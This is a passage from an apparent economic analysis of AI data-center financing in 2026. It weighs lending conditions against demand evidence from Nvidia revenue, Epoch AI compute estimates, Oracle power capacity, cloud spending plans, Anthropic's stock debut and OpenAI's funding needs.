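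The evidence fits expensive and selective lending much better than a general halt. Banks and investors were still offering money in the autumn, though on worse terms for the borrower. In a general halt, completed sites would be unable to refinance and builders would stop work for lack of money. Abilene is the closest example, but financing was only one of two reasons for what happened there.

### The evidence of continuing growth

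Demand for AI computing kept growing after the notice. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI data centers, reported on November 17 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93 percent of this, or roughly $108 billion, came from data centers. One late campus is small in comparison. Epoch AI's estimate for Project Jupiter is $66.3 billion, not all of which will go to Nvidia, and even the full amount is less than two thirds of the company's data center sales in that quarter.

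Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) measures computing power instead of dollars. Using data up to the middle of 2026, it estimates that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth was therefore still very fast shortly before the notice, though much slower than at its peak.

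Both measures support the demand claim, but Nvidia's customers buy many of their chips with borrowed money or money from other AI companies, so that claim partly depends on the lending claim. If loans became scarce, chip orders would probably fall some time later, and the November results would not have shown the drop yet. Chip sales are also weak evidence about power, since a company can own chips that it lacks the power to run.

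Oracle's delivery of 850 megawatts of capacity in the quarter before the notice is better evidence about power. Developers can evidently power large amounts of equipment even while some of their biggest sites are stalled. The trouble in New Mexico and Wisconsin may mean that the largest campuses are harder to power than several smaller ones, because each large campus needs its own power plant or a new high-voltage line.

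The large cloud companies plan to spend about $3 trillion through 2028, according to a 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate. These plans are good evidence of the demand that well-informed companies expect, but that demand may not appear, and the companies can cut their spending. The plans also mean that the industry needs roughly $1.5 trillion in outside financing. One extra percentage point of interest on that sum would cost $15 billion a year.

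The evidence on whether AI companies can pay their suppliers is more mixed. Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81.3 billion, according to Scott. That gives one of the largest buyers of AI computing a lot of money to pay suppliers, and it shows that shareholders were willing to fund an AI company on a huge scale two months after the notice. But Anthropic's money does not help Oracle collect from OpenAI, which expects to use up $278 billion by the end of 2030 and was reportedly falling short of its revenue goal in December. If OpenAI could not pay, demand from other AI companies would help Oracle only if they wanted the same sites at a similar price and the sites had power.
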